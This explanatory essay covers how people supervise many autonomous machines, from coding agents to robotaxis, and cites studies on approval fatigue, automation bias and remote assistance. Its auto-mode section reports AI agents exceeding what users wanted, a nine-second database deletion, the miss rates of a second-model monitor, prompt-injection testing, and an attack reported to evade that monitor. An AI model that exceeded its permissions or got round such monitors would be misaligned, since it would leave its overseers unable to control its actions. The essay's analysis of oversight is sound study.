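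Sometimes the task itself limits how many machines can work on it. Olsen and Wood first started all their robots in one corner of the maze, but had to spread them around the edge because they got in each other's way. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found the same limit, which they call task saturation, when several operators shared a group of robots.

### How long agents work alone

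To apply these formulas to AI agents, one needs to know how long agents run before a person gets involved. The largest public source is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions using software that kept the researchers from reading individual conversations. The interactions came from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies build on its models. The API data covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could see only separate tool calls and couldn't link them into sessions. In Claude Code, they could follow whole sessions.

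For Claude Code, the researchers measured how long each turn lasted. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then dropped somewhat.

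If a user needs a minute to read each result and write the next instruction, the median 45-second turn gives a fan-out of 45 ÷ 60 + 1, or about 1.8. The first agent is already waiting before the user has finished with a second. A 45-minute turn that takes 15 minutes to review gives a fan-out of 4. Fan-out therefore depends mostly on which tasks the user hands over. It also depends on averages, and a few very long turns could make the average turn much longer than the median.

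Turn length is a rough proxy for neglect time. A turn ends when the agent stops or gets a new instruction, whether or not the user was watching, so its length is much closer to what Olsen and Wood call activity time. An agent that runs for 45 minutes may have gone wrong after five. Anthropic also points out that more capable models may shorten turns by doing the same work faster, while more ambitious tasks lengthen them. Its number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may explain part of the drop in turn length.

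The figures also come from a period when Claude Code asked for approval by default, so turns may be longer now. Anthropic has since reported, from about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. That is half of a normal working week, though users must spend some of it waiting rather than supervising.

Faster agents are likely to lower fan-out, as faster robots did in the maze. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes and its user takes 2 minutes to review the result, so the user can run six agents. If a new model does the same work in 4 minutes, fan-out falls to three. The user still finishes one review every 2 minutes, so the three faster agents produce the same amount of reviewed work as the six slower ones.

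### Developers with several agents

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents. Eight said they usually ran three sessions at once. The developers' maximums were generally between three and eight, although one described handing small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several agents and 49% with one.

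If an agent can work alone for twice as long as its user needs to deal with it, the basic formula gives three agents per user. The developers had started running more than one agent to fill the time they spent waiting. One said that with five or six running, they were nearly always answering questions or redirecting something. All 14 described coordinating and monitoring the agents as real work, and one compared it to being a quarterback across three sessions.

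The developers also described both kinds of waiting. Some agents queued while a developer was absorbed in another session, and others had stopped to ask a question in a window nobody was looking at. The developers missed errors and requests for clarification most often. Returning to an agent also took time, because they often couldn't remember what they had asked it to do. Olsen and Wood count the time spent recalling the task as part of interaction time, and expect it to grow with the number of machines.

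Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that plans which tasks can run together, shows the state of each agent and flashes when one needs an answer. Sixteen other developers each worked on two 20-minute blocks of six small programming tasks, one block with the dashboard and one without.

| | Without the dashboard | With the dashboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
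| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Developers who completed all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

Throughput rose by 63%, which fits Cummings and Mitchell's finding that unnoticed problems cause most of the waiting. But the dashboard also helped with planning, so better alerts may not explain the whole increase.

It's doubtful whether the developers supervised the extra agents equally well. They didn't feel more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent with the dashboard. The experiment also didn't require them to review any code, which is often the longest part of dealing with a coding agent. Reviewing each task properly would have increased interaction time and probably lowered the best number of agents. Only about four of the six tasks could sensibly run at once, because two changed the same file and another depended on an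 earlier task.

It is also getting harder to say what counts as one agent. According to *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), the main agent in recent coding products can decide during a job to start other agents, give them tasks and combine their results. In one run, 20 sub-agents started within 11 seconds, and 18 of them hadn't finished by the deadline. The user has only one conversation, so interaction time may hardly change. But if each sub-agent took one action every 5 seconds, the 20 together would take 240 actions a minute.

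The main agent has a similar job to the route planner in *RoboLeader*. It frees up the user's time by taking over the coordination, but it can't increase the user's capacity to check the results. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation from the same research as Perkins and colleagues' model, criticises older fan-out models for covering only one-to-one interaction. Those older models don't fit a user who gives one instruction to an agent that passes it on to 20 others.

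### A queue of software flaws

A queue can also build up after agents have finished their work. Suppose a group of agents looks for security flaws in widely used software and reports them to the people who maintain it. For each report, a maintainer has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else.

A vehicle that is waiting for help makes no new requests, so six vehicles can never have more than six requests outstanding. The queue of flaw reports has no such limit, because an agent that reports a flaw can go straight on to the next one. If the agents report 50 flaws a day and the maintainers can deal with 20, the backlog grows by 30 a day and reaches 3,000 after 100 days. Doubling the number of agents makes it grow by 80 a day without increasing the number of fixes.

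Fan-out doesn't fit this case, because the agents' neglect time is practically unlimited and the formula would allow any number of them. The maintainers' capacity to handle reports is a better guide. One remedy is to make agents stop when a certain number of their reports are waiting, so that they need human attention to continue, much as vehicles do. Another is to shorten the time people spend on each report, for example by requiring agents to include a tested fix, though someone still has to review the fix.

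### Changing the level of automation with the workload

Fan-out formulas use averages, but workload comes in bursts. An operator with four vehicles may have nothing to do for ten minutes and then get three requests at once. Adaptive automation is meant to even out the workload by having the computer take over some tasks when the operator is overloaded and hand them back when the workload drops. Handing them back keeps the operator involved, since people with nothing to do for an hour tend to stop paying attention.

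The computer needs some way to detect overload, and Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of trigger for the automation. The computer can follow a model of the mission and switch on the automation during parts that planners expect to be difficult. It can also respond to the operator's performance, for example by counting errors, or to signals from the body, such as brain waves or heart rate. A mission model can't account for an ambush, and a trigger based on errors works only after the operator has made some. Body signals need sensors and can be wrong. In one experiment by Dorneich and colleagues, brain-wave sensors classified people's workload correctly about 70% of the time.

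In 1996, a team led by Parasuraman compared adaptive and constant automation in a 90-minute flight simulation. In the adaptive versions, people took back manual control of an automated task for a period in the middle of the simulation. Afterwards, they monitored their instruments significantly better than people whose automation had stayed on throughout. It made little difference whether the timing of the handover was based on a model or on the person's errors.

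Parasuraman's team reported a second trial in 2009, in which people picked out targets from UAVs and planned routes for ground vehicles. The automation came on when people missed too many changes on a map. It improved their situation awareness, workload and performance on a secondary task substantially more than automation that didn't adapt.

The evidence for using body signals to trigger automation is weaker. Wilson and Russell found that people did better when several such signals triggered automation than with no automation, and better still when the trigger was fitted to each individual. But Chen and colleagues note that neither this study nor two earlier ones based on brain waves showed an advantage over constant automation. In one of the earlier studies, people did just as well when changes in the automation had nothing to do with their own brain waves.

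For AI agents, the simpler triggers are easily available. The program that runs the agents can track how many questions are waiting, how old the oldest is and how quickly the user has been answering. When the queue gets long, the program could give the agents more freedom, as adaptive automation in a vehicle usually would, or it could give the user less to supervise by starting no new tasks until the queue gets shorter.

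Agents can reasonably have more freedom over actions that the user can undo. If the online shop's programmer has five questions waiting, an agent could choose the name of a test file without asking. Letting the agent issue refunds for the same reason would be a bad idea, because an overloaded programmer is the least likely to catch a wrong one. Starting fewer tasks reduces output somewhat but doesn't weaken any check. In the queueing table above, going from six vehicles to four reduces the number working only from 4.0 to 3.0 and cuts the average wait by more than half.

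### The cost in surprise

An operator has to know what the automation is doing, but adaptive automation keeps changing what it does. People are bad at noticing such changes. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Mumaw and colleagues in which airline pilots detected only one of 32 unexpected mode changes in an automated system. Adaptive automation makes its changes when the operator is busiest, so they are particularly easy to miss.

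Suppose a scout vehicle normally waits for approval before it leaves the road. Its operator is dealing with two other vehicles, so the computer lets the scout choose its own detours. The operator then looks at the map, sees the scout in a field and assumes it is lost. Ordering it back to the road wastes the time the automation was supposed to save. It is more dangerous when the computer returns a task to the operator without notice, because the task may go undone while the operator assumes the computer is still handling it.

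Parasuraman's team recommended starting with systems that don't take authority away from the operator. The computer can ask permission before it changes the level of automation, or announce the change and let the operator refuse. Asking permission gives an already overloaded operator one more question to answer. For safety, the computer could take certain actions without permission, such as protecting a vehicle's crew. The team also suggested letting operators decide before the mission when the automation should take over.

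Deciding in advance suits agents well because there is usually time to do it. The shop's programmer could set a rule in the morning that if three questions have waited more than ten minutes, the program starts no new tasks, lets the agents carry on with tests, and holds every refund and deployment. A short notice at the top of the screen is enough when the rule takes effect, since the programmer already knows what it means. The notice should stay until the programmer has seen it, and list anything the agents did without asking in the meantime.

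## When approval stops being a check

The programmer's rule helps supervisors who have too much to do. Supervisors can also stop checking because they have too little to do, or because the machine has been right many times in a row. Suppose a scout vehicle has proposed 18 good detours. Its operator will probably approve the nineteenth faster than the first, and may not notice that it crosses a bridge the map shows as destroyed. The vehicle still waits for approval, which keeps it at level 5 of the older scale, but the approval no longer protects it.

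### Complacency, automation bias and lost skill

Complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. Chen and colleagues warn that it can develop when an operator has nothing to do but watch. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that it also occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A programmer with five agents can therefore be overloaded and complacent at the same time.

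The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, which is called a commission error. Approval requests may encourage this because they show the agent's proposal before the user has thought about what to do. People agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists this effect, called anchoring, among the obstacles to overseeing agents.

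Loss of manual skill means people get worse at a job because a machine does it for them. They may not find out until the machine fails and they have to take over.

### The nineteenth diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, looked for all of these effects in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Their 56 engineering students had to diagnose faults in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, order the right repair and keep the system stable during it. One group of 14 worked without help, and three other groups of 14 had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault. For one of these three groups the aid gave only the diagnosis, and for another it also listed what to do. For the last group it carried out those steps itself once the student approved, which is level 5.

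The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over about two hours, and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was imperfect and to check it. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault wasn't especially hard to diagnose. Manzey's team published an earlier paper in 2008 that may describe the same experiment. In Chen and colleagues' summary of that paper, about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

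Eleven of the 18 students who went wrong had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was false. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the mistake slowed down. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. It is a problem for anyone who audits approvals from a log, because the log would show that these 11 students had made all the necessary checks.

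A second experiment gave 88 students the most automated version of the aid. Half of them saw it make a mistake at the start. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. After 5 correct diagnoses, 6 of 44 students followed the wrong one, and after 20, 5 of 44 did.

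This fits poorly with the idea that each success makes people slightly more careless. Whether they had ever seen the aid fail mattered much more in this experiment. But a two-hour session can't show what happens over months of use, and with only 11 errors in total, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from the early mistake, and the students who had seen the mistake kept checking more thoroughly even after that. It therefore seems sensible to let operators see failures during training, though the benefit may be limited to the kind of failure they saw. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms in training. These participants later relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults, but they accepted wrong diagnoses as readily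 as the others. Similarly, an operator who has seen a scout miss a ditch may still trust its choice of bridge.

### Taking over again

In the last part of the first experiment, all the students had to work by hand. Those whose aid had left repairs to them controlled the oxygen supply considerably better than at the start, while those whose aid had done the repairs controlled it slightly worse. The effect was weak, and it didn't extend to diagnosing faults, which all the groups had continued to practise in some form. Chen and colleagues report the same pattern in the 2008 paper, which recommended medium levels of automation for jobs that require people to keep their manual skills.

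An experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) found a related effect on decision-making, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. People made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system and then had to make them without it. Manzey and colleagues report that people took longer to decide after using the system, and that the slowdown was greatest in a group whose system chose an action and asked only for consent. Endsley and Kiris found that people with poorer situation awareness were slower to recover. They thought the likely cause was the change from working a problem out to passively following the system's answer.

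The person who has only approved the agent's work will therefore be the slowest to take over from it. If the online shop's agent breaks the checkout page and can't repair it, the programmer has to understand code that they approved but never worked through.

The shop may still be better off with the agent. The aid in the capsule raised correct diagnoses to nearly 100%, compared with about 91% for students working alone, and it lowered their workload. If faults are frequent and the aid rarely misdiagnoses them, it can be worth having even though people handle its mistakes badly, depending on how much harm one accepted mistake does.

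### How Claude Code's users approve

Most of the figures for agents come from Anthropic. In describing how it built auto mode, the company reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a higher figure, 97%.

The February study of agent autonomy shows how habits differ with experience and with the task.

| What Anthropic measured | Newer users, or the simplest tasks | Experienced users, or complex tasks |
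| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

The first two rows describe Claude Code and the last describes Anthropic's public API. The data could mean that people abandon oversight as they get comfortable, and do so most on complicated jobs, where mistakes are hardest to see. Anthropic prefers another reading, that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. That would explain why auto-approval and interruptions rise together.

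The interruption figures support Anthropic's reading less than they seem to, because they are measured per turn and experienced users may give the agent longer turns. If, for example, a new user's turns have 10 actions each and an experienced user's have 30, a 5% interruption rate for the new user means one interruption per 200 actions, while a 9% rate for the experienced user means one per 333. The experienced user would then interrupt a larger share of turns but intervene less often per action.

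People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

The other two rows are also ambiguous. Approval requests were still the default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just reflect people finding the setting. Approving every step is also less practical in a long job, and complex jobs may come disproportionately from experienced users. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds because the model that classified the tool calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

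Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This fits the idea that they put their attention where it has the most influence. But a user can reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

### Two reviewers who accept 93%

Acceptance rates can't decide between these readings. Suppose two reviewers each see the same 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful.

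| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Requests accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reviewer | 20 of 20 | 50 of 980 | 930 |
| Second reviewer | 0 of 20 | 70 of 980 | 930 |

Both reviewers accept 93% of the requests. The first refuses every harmful request and a few harmless ones. The second refuses commands that look unfamiliar but accepts all the harmful ones. A perfect reviewer would accept 98% of these requests, so a high acceptance rate isn't in itself a bad sign.

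The useful figure is the catch rate:

catch rate = harmful requests refused ÷ harmful requests shown

In ordinary work, nobody can calculate what share of harmful requests a reviewer catches, because some get through unnoticed and the total is unknown. An experimenter can measure this catch rate by planting a known number of errors and counting how many the reviewer stops.

### What planted errors have shown

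Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced the real command in one permission prompt, at some point in each tester's session, with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. But they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful. Only a very large correction for these effects would turn 13.6% into a dependable check. For individual commands, at least, approval seems to have become mostly a habit.

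The study doesn't test whether experienced users monitor well, because someone who has turned on auto-approval never sees the approval prompt. Anthropic's figures don't answer that question. To test it, an experimenter would have to plant harmful actions in sandboxed, auto-approved sessions and count how many users interrupted before the damage became permanent. Even an attentive user can be too late to stop some actions, such as the database deletion that took nine seconds.

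Planted errors can also test how well people review finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The participants knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects that the researchers had results for.

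Asking participants how confident they were would not have helped much, because they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. Time spent on the task was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, presumably reading or thinking. Counting clicks and keystrokes could easily make the weaker reviewers look more active.

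More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden defects. The six beginners fixed 17% and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If programmers lose their skill by delegating everything, they may therefore become worse at reviewing the agent's work as well as at taking over from it. In earlier interviews by the same team, one user said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" from delegating.

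A recent failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The students in the capsule experiment, however, stayed careful for much longer after an early mistake. With numbers this small, it's hard to say which result is more typical, or how often an organisation would need to remind its reviewers that agents fail.

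Designers can also use planted errors to test their displays. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A designer who had only asked users whether they liked the display might have considered it a success.

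The online shop could run a small version of such a test. Each month, its program could mix ten fake harmful requests in with the real ones and carry out none of the fakes, even if the programmer approves them. The programmer should agree to this beforehand but not know when the fakes will come. One month's results would be enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, but they would give only a rough estimate of how many harmful requests a reviewer catches, because someone who catches half of them overall would catch anywhere from two to eight of the ten in nearly every month.

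### Letting a second model approve

If people refuse so few dangerous commands, a second model may be better than they are at reviewing routine commands. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model for this purpose.

Anthropic explains that auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately, as do actions covered by the user's own narrow allow rules. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the programmer can review and reverse them later. Everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, goes to the second model. The sorting depends mostly on what an action could damage, as Safin and Balta recommend.

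The second model works in two steps. A fast filter gives a yes or no answer and blocks if in doubt. If it blocks an action, the model processes the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides. In both steps it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the decision.

Anthropic measured both false alarms and misses. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. Of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the two steps together missed 17%, compared with about 7% for the fast filter alone. The second step therefore removes most of the false alarms but adds misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misclassified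 it as something the user had consented to.

With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample includes only cases that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

False alarms do less harm than misses here, because the agent can usually find another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

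### The August 2026 evaluation

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from its study of 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed six that testers had refused.

Asking people to approve every command on top of auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, while interrupting them each time. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. People might check better if they saw far fewer prompts, but even early in their sessions the testers refused only about one dangerous command in six.

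Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. The company used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own modes, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only accounts that agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

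Outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used the results to strengthen the second model, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material it will read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode.

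Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result. Later in August, Willison reported that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that auto mode can stop an attacker who keeps looking for new ones.

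The harm from the remaining 11% depends on what the agent can access. Suppose the shop's agents try one dangerous command a week. A person who refuses 13.6% of them would let through about 45 a year, and auto mode would let through about six. That is a large improvement if each one loses the shop an afternoon's work, but not nearly enough if any of them could delete the customer database and its backups. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which protects the shop even when every reviewer makes a mistake.

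The comparison also depends on what users would do otherwise. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, but few people seem to work that way. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with nearly all checks off, and that 62% of users have either chosen that mode at some point or told the program to stop asking about system commands. For many of them, auto mode adds a check.

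For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. This review may work better once the routine prompts are gone. The shop's programmer might then see two or three deployment requests a week instead of a hundred prompts a day. With so few, the programmer could work out what each deployment should change before opening the agent's version, to avoid anchoring on it. An occasional fake deployment request would show whether the programmer was still reading the requests.

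## When the machine asks for help

Even a programmer who reads every request carefully can judge only the requests that arrive. A person with many machines can't watch them all, so each machine has to recognise when it needs help. The scout vehicle at the flooded ford could fail in four ways. It could drive into the water without asking. It could ask about every puddle until its operator stopped paying attention. It could ask only once the water had reached its motor. Or it could ask in good time, be wrongly told that the ford was shallow, and drive in.

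Robotaxis (driverless taxis) have had versions of all four problems on public streets. Their owners employ people to provide remote assistance, advising the vehicle from a distance while it controls its own driving. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a reply to questions from US Senator Edward Markey, compares this job at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to a dispatcher's work with human drivers. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck should still reach a safe state, for example by pulling off the freeway.

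### A Waymo request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how remote assistance works at the robotaxi company. Suppose a car reaches roadworks where an unusual pattern of cones might close a lane or shift it sideways. The car's software sends a question about which lane the cones close. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the software may request such confirmation even when it could proceed confidently without it.

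Waymo's system passes the question to an available assistant trained in that type of request. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video. They can answer the question, mark a lane as closed or tell the car to use a particular lane. In the hardest cases, they can propose a path for the car to follow. Some requests are much simpler, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean.

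Meanwhile, the car keeps working on the problem. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. When an answer arrives, the software compares it with the current scene and can follow it immediately, follow it later or reject it. In one case Waymo describes, an assistant proposed a path and the car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking it. The exchange usually lasts seconds, and the assistant can then help any other car in the fleet. If the car still can't continue, it stops, and Waymo may send someone to drive it away.

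Assistants also deal with emergencies. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The child had minor injuries.

This arrangement doesn't match any single level of the older scale. A Motional car stops and sends its assistant a plan to approve, which is level 5. A Waymo car that resolves its own question drives on without approval, which is closer to level 6, except that the assistant has no set time in which to object.

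Waymo has compared the assistant to a friend on the phone. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* argues that the assistants are remote drivers in a very real sense, though not full teleoperators. Which description is more accurate depends on the request. An assistant can't turn the wheel, but if a car is waiting for a yes or no, the answer may decide whether it moves.

### Tesla's last resort

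Tesla's robotaxis in Austin also drive themselves, and both the cars and their riders can ask for help. Tesla's assistants can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems or change its route. If all else fails, they can drive it. Tesla says in its reply that an assistant can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). The car first checks the quality of the connection.

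At 10 mph, with a round-trip delay of half a second, the car would travel 2.2 m, about half its length, before a response to something on the screen took effect. At that delay, the limit is cautious by the standard of the delay experiments, but Tesla didn't tell Markey how long its actual delay is.

Waymo has built a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained assistant can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says nobody has used this tool outside training.

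Tesla allows remote driving so that a badly placed car can be moved without waiting for the emergency services or a Tesla employee. This is useful if a car rejects all the advice it gets. But the assistant has to give that one car their full attention throughout the drive, so remote driving would clear the streets slowly if hundreds of cars got stuck at the same time.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

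Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that on 17 February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each assistant therefore covered about 43 cars, far more than the fan-out in any of the experiments with ground robots. If all the cars were in service, the most attention each could get on average was:

70 people × 60 minutes ÷ 3,000 cars = 1.4 minutes per car per hour

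The real figure must be lower, because assistants spend some of their time waiting for requests, and some of the 70 handle collisions and other emergencies. If the assistants were busy 70% of the time, each car would get about one minute.

Waymo's weekly totals set another limit on human attention, one that doesn't depend on how many cars are in service. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes a week. Each week the cars drive more than 4 million miles and complete more than 400,000 trips. That leaves at most 11 seconds of human attention per mile, or 1.8 minutes per trip.

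There are too few remote assistants to be driving the cars, but enough to answer a ten-second question roughly once a mile. That would be a lot of help, so we can't tell from the staffing figures alone how independent the cars are.

The fleet has grown since then. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put it at around 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October 2026. At that size, 70 assistants could give each car at most about one minute of attention per hour. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile have fallen and that it will adjust staffing as the rate changes, so the number of assistants may be different by now. Keeping the February ratio with a fleet of 20,000 would take about 470 people on duty, though fewer might be needed if the cars requested help less often.

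### Senator Markey's questions to seven companies

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about remote assistance, and his staff asked follow-up questions through March. Waymo published its staffing figures on the day it replied to him. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report, gives the results, including these one-way delays between vehicle and assistant.

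| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from overseas | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not reported | Not reported |

Markey's office takes the spread as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The companies replied that their vehicles don't rely on assistants to avoid collisions. Zoox added that a vehicle wouldn't act on outdated advice that conflicted with what was in front of it.

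When remote staff only give advice, the companies have the better argument, because a person needs seconds to understand a scene and the connection adds little to that. If a Waymo car waits five seconds for an answer from the Philippines, an equally quick assistant in Michigan would shorten the wait by about 0.2 seconds. Delay matters much more for remote driving, so the most important gap in the table is the missing information about Tesla's delay.

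The companies' staffing rules differ too. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and have Philippine driving licences. Markey's office objects that they haven't passed a US test. Waymo replied that it trains them in local road rules, checks their driving records, recertifies them every six months and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team in the United States. The other companies require a US licence, though Motional exempts a few employees who can't get one because of a disability. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes they work.

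None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles get help. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential business information. May Mobility added that the figures could mislead because companies have no standard way of counting requests. Waymo argued that the raw number is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the software resolves most of its own requests for help.

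Waymo has a point, because a cautious car may ask for help more often than a reckless one. But that is a reason to publish more detail. Outsiders could learn a good deal from the number of requests per thousand miles, the share of requests where the answer changed what the car did, and the longest waits.

The percentages in Motional's reply don't show whether total requests for help have fallen. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions helped vehicles past unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6% do. This could mean that total requests fell by almost 90% while the number of other requests stayed the same, or that the total stayed the same while other requests rose about ninefold.

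### Driving past school buses without asking

In Texas, cars travelling in either direction must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for buses and then drove on while the signals were still active. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

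Waymo's cars have features that keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that began in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car drove past to get out of the way.

Waymo's account of this sequence doesn't mention a request for help. A car requests help when its software detects uncertainty, and here the software had produced a definite but wrong result. Hiring more assistants would therefore not have helped. Waymo found the first known case, on 22 September, through its own monitoring, and it knows of 12 citations from the following weeks. In November it updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over keeping out of its way.

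Designers can't rely only on a machine's estimate of its own uncertainty, so they also need fixed triggers for requesting help. A rule could require a car that has stopped for a school bus to stay still or ask for help, regardless of the software's confidence estimate. This would usually delay the car only briefly.

People near the car may also see a problem that its software doesn't detect. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a shooting in Austin exposed the limits of a system in which remote assistants respond to requests from the car, because the public may also need urgent help. A police officer who needs a road cleared can't make the software request help, so the officer needs another way to contact the company and someone there to answer.

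### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a jump in requests created a backlog, and late answers added to the congestion.

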